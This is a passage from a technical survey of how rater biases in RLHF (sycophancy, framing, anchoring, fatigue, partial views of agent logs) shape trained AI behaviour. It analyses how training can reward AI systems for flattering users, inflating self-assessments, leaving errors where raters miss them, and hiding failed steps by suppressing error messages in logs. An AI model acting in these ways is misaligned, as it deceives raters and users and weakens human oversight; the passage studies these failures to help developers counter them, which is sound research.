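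*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people can rate less useful answers more highly. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which most outside judges thought the user was in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants rated answers that sided with the user about 9% higher in quality. These answers also left them more convinced that they or the user had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. This fits the r + b model if the participants would, by their own standards, count the worse judgement as a loss.

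Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the misconception in the question. Cheng and colleagues found the same 9% for other people's disputes as for participants' own, but their two experiments differed in too many ways to settle whether the conjecture is right.

A reward model could also learn to favour agreement from raters who have no such bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will have good reason to prefer agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Adding more comparisons in which the user is wrong could correct that mistake.

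### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition for training to make a behaviour more common. Let g be any measure of the behaviour. Here it is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The formula for the trained policy gives the new average of g as the starting policy's average of g × exp(k × r̂), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average leaves

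change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(k × r̂)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the behaviour also tend to have higher values of exp(k × r̂). Training therefore increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive across the starting policy's answers. In the example at k = 1, exp(r̂) is 7.4 for A and 14.9 for B, Z is 11.1 and the covariance is 1.87. The change is 1.87/11.1, or 17 percentage points, which takes B from 50% to 67%. Shapira and colleagues write β for the optimisation strength k.

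For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change equals

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(k × r̂) among them and m₀ is the average among the other answers. The change is small when p is close to 0, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting policy confident in its own knowledge is almost immune. That holds only if training is light. If B starts at 1%, it reaches 2% at k = 1 but 25% at k = 5.

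When k is small, exp(k × r̂) is close to 1 + k × r̂, so the condition for agreement to rise is approximately that agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap. In the example the gap is 0.7, and the approximation gives a B share of 67.5% at k = 1, close to the exact 66.8%. At k = 5 the approximation gives 137%, which is impossible.

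Under stronger training, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 2 and the rest score 0, so corrections average 0.2. If the policy starts evenly split between agreeing and correcting, agreement rises to 62% at k = 1 but falls to 6% at k = 5, because the policy now mostly produces the corrections that score 2. A few extremely persuasive agreeing answers can come to dominate in the same way.

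A similar result holds for best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The change is n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)), where U is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. In the two-answer example, best-of-4 returns B unless all four samples are A, so B's share rises from 50% to 94%.

### Why a majority of biased votes is not enough

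To connect the mean reward gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed pair as one agreeing answer and one correcting answer to the same question. Let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B(x) = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over the mixed pairs for question x

Each term is the score difference that would produce the vote under the Bradley–Terry model. If the votes fit that model, the average of these differences equals the mean reward gap, so B(x) is positive exactly when the gap is. Under the r + b model at β = 1, the gap is the average bias in favour of agreement minus the average true reward lost by agreeing. In the example, this is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7.

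Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a negative B(x). Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of votes overall. But the mild answers contribute 0.9 × 0.41 to B(x) and the bad ones contribute 0.1 × (−4.6), for a total of about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity, because answers that almost always lose have very low scores, which can outweigh the rest even if such answers are rare.

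A negative gap prevents an increase in agreement only when training is very light. By their exact formula, agreement in this example rises from 50% to 57% at k = 1 and to 87% at k = 5, because training quickly makes the terrible agreeing answers rare and then favours the mildly flattering ones.

Real votes may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and then the gap is guaranteed to be positive only if B(x) exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error on the mixed pairs and every win probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of five percentage points, B(x) would have to exceed 0.56, equivalent to a 64% win rate. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B(x) is 0.32 but the fitted gap is slightly negative.

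The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training algorithm that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models have errors from limited data, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these could change the predicted effect.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

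The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so greater size did not help within that range. The test did not cover the much larger reward models that developers often use. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging language. That would still be an exploitable bias, but a different one from a preference for agreement.

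They next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to answers from a different language model. As n grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common where the gap was positive and less common where it was negative. Since they used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, this mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model also agreed with mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

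None of these tests traced a gap back to the votes behind it. Ferrara and colleagues could make that link for signatures because they had planted the biases themselves. The evidence on real raters' bias towards agreement is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* measured several kinds of sycophancy as optimisation against Claude 2's preference model increased. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinion and repeated the user's mistakes. Under best-of-n sampling, it repeated the user's mistakes less often and was less inclined to adopt their wrong answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings were probably not its only source.

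### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained policy, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that training produces it if the penalty is

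λ = (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero when that number is negative. The formula gives a separate penalty for each prompt. Since that would be expensive to compute, they also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

In the example, the penalty λ is 0.7 at any k. It lowers B's score to A's, so B stays at 50% and the average true reward stays at 1.60. The penalty stops training from making flattery more common, but it does not undo the bias. Training with unbiased raters would have reduced B to 2% at k = 5, and matching that would require a penalty of 1.5, the full size of the bias.

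Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activity to score each answer for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and used best-of-n with up to 32 samples. As n increased, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalised one. Papadatos and Freedman left to later work how much the penalty reduces overall performance.

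Any such penalty depends on its detector. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer selects only the facts that suit the user, and can be hard to tell from neutrality. If the detector misses such agreement, a policy trained with the penalty can still raise its score by agreeing implicitly.

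## Framing, anchoring and fatigue as rater models

The flattery example took the bias term b as given. For framing, anchoring and fatigue, a formula can relate the size of the error to factors such as what the rater expected or how long the session has lasted. From that formula, we can tell which features of an output raise its rating. Few researchers have measured these biases in people who rate AI answers, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields. The framing formula comes from experiments with money, the anchoring formula from studies of how people take advice, and most measurements of fatigue from surveys and data labelling.

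### Framing

A saving of 100 euros will please someone who expected nothing and disappoint someone who expected 150. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built such reactions into prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and extended in 1992. It holds that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, such as what they expected or already had. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀, the perceived value is

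v = (z − z₀)^0.88 if z is at or above z₀

v = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 if z is below z₀

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO* that Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent 0.88 and the loss weight 2.25 by offering people gambles for money and asking what certain sum they would accept in place of each one. Both values are medians, and individuals differed.

The saving of 100 is worth 57.5 when measured from 0, but −70.4 when measured from 150, because it is then a shortfall of 50. If raters judge by v, a system can raise its ratings by choosing the reference point.

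An assistant can change how a rater values its work without saying anything false. Suppose a coding assistant repairs eight of the ten faults in a program. If its report begins "eight faults repaired", the rater may count up from zero and value the work at 6.2. If it begins "two faults remain", the rater may compare the result with ten repairs and value the same work at −4.1.

Because v depends only on the difference between z and z₀, lowering the reference point by one unit raises the rating exactly as much as improving the outcome by one unit. Training will favour whichever change is easier for the policy to learn. The gain is largest for work that would otherwise fall just short of expectations. Moving from one unit below the reference point to one unit above it adds 3.25 to v, while moving from 99 units above to 101 units above adds only about 1.

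Framing can reverse a ranking only if the rater judges the two answers against different reference points. A rater who uses the same z₀ for both always gives the better outcome the higher v. Suppose one plan saves 110 and mentions that the best possible saving is 150, while another saves 100 and mentions no alternative. If the rater judges the first against 150 and the second against zero, their values are −57.8 and 57.5, so the rater prefers the plan that saves less and mentions no alternative. A rater who sees 110 and 100 side by side may well notice which is larger. The risk is probably greater when quality has no obvious unit, or when raters score one answer at a time.

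No study seems to have fitted this function to people rating AI answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the curve for money gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive text quality, so the figures above illustrate the incentive without measuring it.

The closest study of framing in preference collection is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which tested three ways to bring people's choices closer to what the learning algorithm assumes about them. One experiment showed participants quantities derived from the assumed rater model, another trained participants on that model, and a third changed the wording of the preference question but not the wording of the answers.

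Data labelling offers more direct evidence that presentation can affect a trained model. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language on five versions of the labelling screen. The version affected both the labels and the predictions of models trained on them. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) recounts that labellers flagged more hate speech and more offensive language when the two questions appeared on separate screens, and that models trained on those labels did better on several measures. The experiment shows that presentation can alter labels, but it doesn't measure how much a policy could gain by framing its answers, because the framing came from the screen, which a policy cannot change.

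### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, is a training method that Ethayarajh and colleagues based on the value function. Raters mark each answer as desirable or undesirable, so the method does not need pairs. It also skips the reward model and works from how much training has changed an answer's probability:

h(y) = ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between them, which equals the average of h over the answers the current policy produces. Training then raises the average of

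λ_D × σ(c × (h − z₀)) for desirable answers

λ_U × σ(c × (z₀ − h)) for undesirable answers

The number c, which Ethayarajh and colleagues write as β, controls how soon the curve flattens. The S-shaped σ replaces the exponent 0.88, which made training numerically unstable, but changes still matter less far from the reference point. A policy that makes a desirable answer more likely in some crude way also drifts further from π₀. This drift raises z₀ and cancels the gain, so the policy has to learn what makes the answer desirable.

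The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss weight of 2.25. Both are 1 by default, which removes the extra weight on losses. People tend to weight losses more heavily than gains, but Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when desirable answers had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. They suggest that giving undesirable answers more weight may work better where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

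KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Removing the reference point lowered scores by 3.6 points on a test of varied reasoning tasks and 4.0 points on a test of school mathematics. These results suggest that the shape of the value function helps training, but they do not measure whether the trained system exploits its raters.

The incentive to frame work favourably remains because KTO uses each label without adjustment. Its reference point measures how far the policy has moved, and the formula has no term for what a rater expected from an answer. If raters approve of "eight faults repaired" and disapprove of "two faults remain", KTO makes the first report more likely and the second less likely.

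KTO offers some protection against random mistakes. An answer whose h lies very far from z₀ has almost no effect on training, so KTO can ignore an occasional label that contradicts everything else the policy has learned. It is unlikely to ignore labels that share a bias, because they agree with one another. When raters give contradictory preferences between the same two answers, the default version of KTO shifts probability towards the majority's choice, which is the biased one if most raters respond to the framing.

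### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can pull a later estimate towards it. A simple model of anchoring treats the final score as a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × value + w × anchor

The weight w is 0 for a rater who ignores the anchor and 1 for a rater who copies it. Suppose w is 0.3 and an answer worth 5 contains a self-rating of 9 out of 10. The rater scores it 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9, or 6.2, which is higher than the score for an answer worth 6 that has no self-rating. At β = 1, the rater prefers the self-rated answer in 55% of comparisons, up from 27% without the anchor.

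In the r + b model, the bias term is w × (anchor − value), or 1.2 here. An extra point of self-praise adds 0.3 to the score of an answer that already rates itself, while an extra point of quality adds 0.7. But praise takes the system almost no effort, so this rater model predicts that claims will rise to the top of the scale. If every answer rated itself 10, the anchor would add 3 points to each score. The ranking would again follow true value, with gaps only 70% as large, but the system would always overstate its work to users.

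Chatbots rarely print a score on their answers, but a claim such as "this solution covers every case" or "all tests pass" may have a similar effect. Some raters will discount such claims or even move away from them (a negative w), and the incentive then disappears or reverses.

Researchers who study advice measure w by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and asking again. Someone who first says 40, sees 60 and settles on 46 has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the advice, so w is 0.3. That is close to the average from earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. So giving weight to an anchor is not always a mistake. The same weight would be harder to defend for an answer's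 praise of itself, which carries much less information than a colleague's second opinion.

No study seems to have measured how much an AI answer's claims about its own quality sway the people rating it. Rosbach and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI system's estimates. They judged half of the images under time pressure. In a weighted-average model of the results, the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Time pressure increased the AI estimate's influence, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more.

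The AI generally improved the experts' accuracy, so much of that weight was probably justified. But in about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. If raters gave an answer's self-rating as much weight as these experts gave the AI, the answer worth 5 would score close to 7.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compares AI systems with people on an anchoring index, where 0 means no pull and 1 means full adoption of the anchor. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45, while people in an earlier study with the same questions averaged 0.61. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore reduce anchoring without removing it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight AI judges gave lower scores when the prompt included anchoring information about earlier evaluations. The largest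 average drop was 0.71 points. The study compared whole prompt templates, so it does not separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the surrounding text.

An anchor can also come from the previous item in the queue. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that in three crowdsourced datasets, the label or score an item received depended on what came before it. The effect could lower the score of an item that followed a poor one, as if w were positive, or raise it by contrast, as if w were negative. A system gains little from this when the order is random, because it can't control what precedes its answer. The effect would matter more if raters always saw several answers from the same system in a row, since a weak first answer could make the next look better.

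### Three ways tiredness could change ratings

Lindner and El-Assady expect people's energy and motivation to change as they work, but most rater models ignore these changes. The B-Pref benchmark simulates raters who make mistakes, skip comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw most recently. Lindner and El-Assady object that these simulated raters are not based on human data or on research into cognitive biases.

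There is no standard formula for how fatigue affects raters. It could make them less consistent, make them rely on visible cues, or stop them checking for errors, and each change rewards a different kind of output.

If tiredness makes raters less consistent, it lowers β. When β falls from 1 to 0.2, an answer that is worse by one point wins 45% of comparisons instead of 27%, so fatigue helps weaker answers at the expense of stronger ones.

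Whether this creates an influence incentive depends on what causes the tiredness. Suppose it comes only from time spent working, and half of all comparisons take place at β = 1 and half at β = 0.2. The better answer then wins 64% of comparisons, and a standard reward model estimates its lead at 0.58 points instead of 1. The ranking is still correct, and no answer can gain by changing its style.

An answer that is tiring to read can lower β in its own comparison. A weak answer would then win more often if it were convoluted than if it were clear, so training could favour obscure writing when the policy can't produce a better answer. Two things limit this incentive. A low β brings the weak answer's win rate closer to 50% but never above it, so a better answer is still more likely to win. And if a tiring answer makes the rater careless later in the session, the weak answers in those later comparisons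 benefit, and a reward model that scores answers separately gives the tiring answer no credit for this.

A tired rater who relies on cues can make the worse answer the favourite. Suppose the rater simply picks the longer answer in a share q of comparisons and judges properly in the rest. The longer answer then wins with probability

(1 − q) × σ(β × its lead in true reward) + q

If the longer answer is worse by one point and β is 1, it wins more than half the time once q exceeds about 32%. The system can benefit from writing longer answers if some of its raters are already tired, even if it does nothing to tire them.

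A rater who stops checking rewards hidden errors. Let s be the chance that the rater finds an error in an answer. The answer then wins with probability

s × σ(β × lead with the error found) + (1 − s) × σ(β × lead with the error missed)

Suppose one answer looks worth 8 but contains an error that reduces its true reward to 5, and a competing answer has no errors and is worth 6. At β = 1, the rater prefers the flawed answer 39% of the time if they find the error in 80% of cases, and 76% of the time if they find it in 20%. The system gains by making its answers look polished and by leaving mistakes where they take effort to find, such as in a citation or a rarely used branch of a program.

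The table gives the win rate of an answer that is worse than its rival by one point.

| Effect of tiredness | Fresh rater | Tired rater | What gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| β falls from 1 to 0.2 | 27% | 45% | Weak answers that are hard to judge |
| Picks the longer answer in 40% of comparisons | 27% | 56% | Length |
| Finds a hidden error 20% of the time instead of 80% | 39% | 76% | Errors that take work to find |

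### Evidence on tiredness and effort

Surveys provide good evidence that people take shortcuts. Eckman and colleagues describe how respondents save effort by choosing the first acceptable option, choosing the same position in every row of a grid, or answering "no" to avoid follow-up questions. Eye-tracking studies found that people do not read every option in a long list, and other research found that they take more shortcuts as questionnaires get longer.

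The evidence from labelling is less clear. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. Leaving a tweet unflagged may have been easier, or the labellers may have grown used to the language, but the experiment could not test either explanation. Practice can also improve labelling over time, which would counteract fatigue.

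The largest relevant experiment concerns effort more than tiredness. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for carbon dioxide emissions figures in company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. People who had to correct the errors they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

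Ten items are too few to exhaust most people, so the experiment supports a simpler version of the stop-checking model, in which raters let errors pass because objecting takes work. Requiring a written reason for every harsh score in a preference task might have the same effect. Features of the answer can also reduce checking. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors when answers sounded assertive, a result that did not depend on fatigue.

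In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi used votes from 227 people, who tended to prefer longer answers. No study seems to have measured whether such a preference grows during a session. A developer could test this by showing raters the same pairs early and late in a session. If tiredness lowers β, the late win rates should move towards 50% for every pair. If tired raters rely more on length, longer answers should win more often, even when they are worse. If they stop checking for errors, win rates should change most in pairs where the developer has planted a hidden error.

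Distinguishing framing, anchoring and fatigue helps a developer choose a remedy. A developer who knows which comparisons are unreliable can assign them a lower β, so that they influence the reward model less. Horter and colleagues did this for cognitive biases in general, using a language model to estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias. They trained on simulated labels that favoured the biased option three times out of four. The resulting system answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with about 2% when β was fixed. The gain depended on detecting the bias, and accuracy improved by no more than one percentage point for types of bias that the detector recognised less than 55% of the time.

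### Raters under strain

A tired rater and a distressed rater may make different mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions and delay any practical advice. They represent the ratings as a mixture. Let p₀ be the probability that unstrained raters prefer such an answer, f the share of ratings given under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The observed probability is

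p = p₀ + f × δ

If strain affects a fifth of the ratings and raises the preference for an answer by 15 percentage points in those ratings, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to that split gives the answer a reward lead of 0.12 points. Training then multiplies the answer's odds by exp(k × 0.12), which is about 1.13 at k = 1 and 1.8 at k = 5. A modest change in a minority of ratings can therefore have a noticeable effect on the policy if optimisation is strong.

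If shared working conditions give the answers of n raters a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is divided by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but does not change its average size, f × δ.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration. They collected no ratings and note that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare chatbot answers. A developer could still check some of the model's predictions within a single session. If distressing material causes the change, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow as more of the recent prompts concern subjects such as abuse or self-harm. Testing this requires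 records of who rated what and when, which AI companies seldom publish.

The planned pilot study would run 200 prompts on three successive training stages of one public language model to test whether the measures of emotional style are reliable. Differences between the stages could show that training changed the model's style, but not that strained raters caused the change.

### Rating as a survey

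Survey researchers already have methods for studying many of these problems. D'Alonzo and colleagues, who judge RLHF by the standards of survey research, also compare it with content moderation, since its results determine what a system may say. They focus on how developers select and instruct raters. Developers tell raters what counts as good behaviour before they begin, and often filter out or merge their disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues find particular weaknesses in construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to, and in how developers define the population that the raters represent.

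On this view, framing comes partly from the developer. Instructions that describe an ideal answer give raters a reference point before they read any output, and a different description could lead to different ratings of the same output. People are especially easy to influence this way when they have no settled opinion and form one while answering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in one direction.

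Eckman and colleagues recommend several tools from survey practice. Developers can test the wording of a task on a small group first, place items with known answers in the queue, and record how long people spend on each screen. In surveys, prompts to slow down made people take more time without causing more of them to quit. Randomising the order of items prevents a single order from affecting every rater in the same way, although each item can still influence the next.

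Randomising does not help when the answer itself contains a self-rating or a flattering baseline, because every rater sees that passage. To measure the passage's effect, a developer would have to show some raters the same answer without it.

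## Raters with a partial view, an impulsive side or changing standards

Framing, anchoring and fatigue distort how a rater judges an answer. Ratings can also mislead because the rater saw only part of the work, kept watching on impulse, or now wants something different from when the system started. The Boltzmann-rational model rules out these last three problems by assuming that raters see everything relevant, choose by true reward and keep a fixed standard. Three formal models drop those assumptions and show what a system can gain as a result.

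### A partial view

An assistant that browses websites and runs commands does much of its work out of sight, and the user may rate it on a short log or a closing message. Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to the sequence of events s after seeing o. If G(s) is the return of that sequence, meaning its total reward, then

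believed return of o = sum of B(s | o) × G(s) over every sequence s

The rater chooses between two observations using the usual Boltzmann formula, but with believed returns in place of true ones. A developer who assumes that raters see everything will therefore fit a reward model to believed returns. In the r + b model, the bias term b is here the believed return minus the true return.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an assistant that installs software. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose the user dislikes this enough that a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

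If the log shows the driver installation but nothing about CUDA, the assistant either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let h be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The table assumes installing CUDA works half the time.

| Policy | True return | Believed return, h = 0.5 | Believed return, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
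| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At h = 0.5, the rater values the unclear log at −2, halfway between the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure. A logged failure is worth −4, so hiding the error improves the rating. Training selects for hiding errors whenever h is below 5/6, or about 83%. Above that, the rater is suspicious enough of an unclear log that honest logging gets the higher rating.

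Suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If it installs only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But at h = 0.9, a rater who sees the resulting log suspects a cover-up and values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5, because the rater can see from the full log that nothing was hidden. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail. No value of h leads training to the best policy here, because trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. It produces the same log as stopping when it fails and a visible success when it works.

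### Padded logs

A second example concerns installing NumPy, a numerical library for the programming language Python. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, while a failure produces an error. The assistant can also switch on detailed logging, which proves success but gives the user a long log to read. Suppose success is worth 5 points, failure −1 and the long log −1, and installation works half the time. Relative to stopping after Python, a quiet installation is worth 2 points on average and a detailed one 1.5.

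Let t be the probability that the rater gives to a quiet success when NumPy does not appear in the log. Stopping has a believed return of 5t. If t is above 0.3, this beats the 1.5 points for detailed logging, and training favours an assistant that never tries to install NumPy but gets credit for it anyway. If t is below 0.3, training favours the long log. Training never favours the quiet installation, although it is the best policy, because it produces the same log as stopping when it succeeds and an error that stopping would have avoided when it fails.

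Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by fitting reward models to simulated raters' choice probabilities and computing the best policy for each fitted model. In the CUDA example, the policy changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the theory in all but four of the settings they tried.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe both kinds of failure in terms of the rater's errors. A policy's average overestimation is the average amount by which raters overvalue its work, counting zero whenever they do not. Average underestimation is the same quantity for undervalued work. Lang and colleagues then compare the learned policy with a truly optimal one.

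- Deceptive inflation occurs when the learned policy has a higher average overestimation and a higher believed return. The assistant that hides failed installations is an example.
- Overjustification occurs when the learned policy has a lower average underestimation and a lower true return. The assistant that pads its log is an example. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

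Deception here means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and it does not require intent.

Their main theorem is that a suboptimal policy learned in this way must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is an identity:

believed return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

The learned policy has a higher believed return than the optimal policy but a lower true return. Compared with the optimal policy, the rater must therefore overestimate the learned policy's return more or underestimate it less, and either difference meets one of the definitions.

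The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the belief-based formula, a developer who fits the standard model, and observations that are determined by what happened. It also assumes that the two policies conflict, meaning that each is optimal only by its own measure. It doesn't predict how often such conflicts arise or how much harm they do. Overestimation alone doesn't prove a conflict, since Lang and colleagues give examples in which raters overestimate an optimal policy. The theorem extends to direct preference optimisation.

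All of this can happen with a rater who chooses rationally. The rater in the CUDA example prefers the log that is more likely to reflect good work. The belief behind that preference could even come from correct Bayesian reasoning, starting from reasonable expectations about how assistants behave. But training changes the assistant's behaviour, and the rater's belief does not change with it. Lang and colleagues show that for a perfect reasoner who knows the exact policy, average believed return equals average true return, though they call this case unrealistic. Rested, attentive raters would still reward the hidden error unless they could see it.

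A rater may also lack information because the outcome has not happened yet. A user may approve of confident advice about a purchase and regret the purchase a month later. *RLHS* (2025) treats such wrong predictions about outcomes as a separate problem, because the model of Lang and colleagues counts only what the user gains during the interaction, not its effects on the user's later behaviour and well-being.

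### When the developer knows what raters believe

A developer who knew what raters believed could credit each rating to the events they had in mind. That helps, but it may not be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons then determine the return function up to a constant and a set of possible changes that they call the ambiguity:

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here Γ maps rewards for individual states to returns for whole sequences, and B maps returns to believed returns. The ambiguity contains every change to the returns that state rewards could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees, so these changes don't affect the votes.

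In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the rater considers both equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for success with the messages off and subtracting 100 from the reward for success with them on leaves every believed return unchanged. A developer could fit these altered rewards to the votes perfectly and then train an assistant that always switches off error messages. The NumPy example doesn't have this ambiguity, because the other logs provide enough information to determine the rewards in the unclear case.

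Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings, two from each example. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, and training that modelled the beliefs correctly found it in three. Both CUDA settings were ambiguous. With the beliefs modelled correctly, the assistant still hid errors in one of them, and the researchers attribute the success in the other to luck. When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. When there is ambiguity, some of the return functions that fit the votes can lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

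*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present, because nobody assigns probabilities to every sequence of events that could occur on a computer. The rater's evaluation is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values the feature. If a rater approves of a robot because they think its hand has grasped a ball, but the hand is only in front of the ball, the developer should attribute the approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

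The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations vary in enough independent ways to cover the feature combinations that can occur. A rater who always believes that two features appear together in the same proportion gives no information about their separate values. Lang and Forré also prove that the developer does not need the rater's exact list of features. A richer model is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true belief model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

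### An impulsive side

Clicks and viewing time also serve as ratings, and people often keep watching when they would rather stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that learns from such behaviour to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take them away.

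Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, set to 1 here.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
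- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. So

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

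average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

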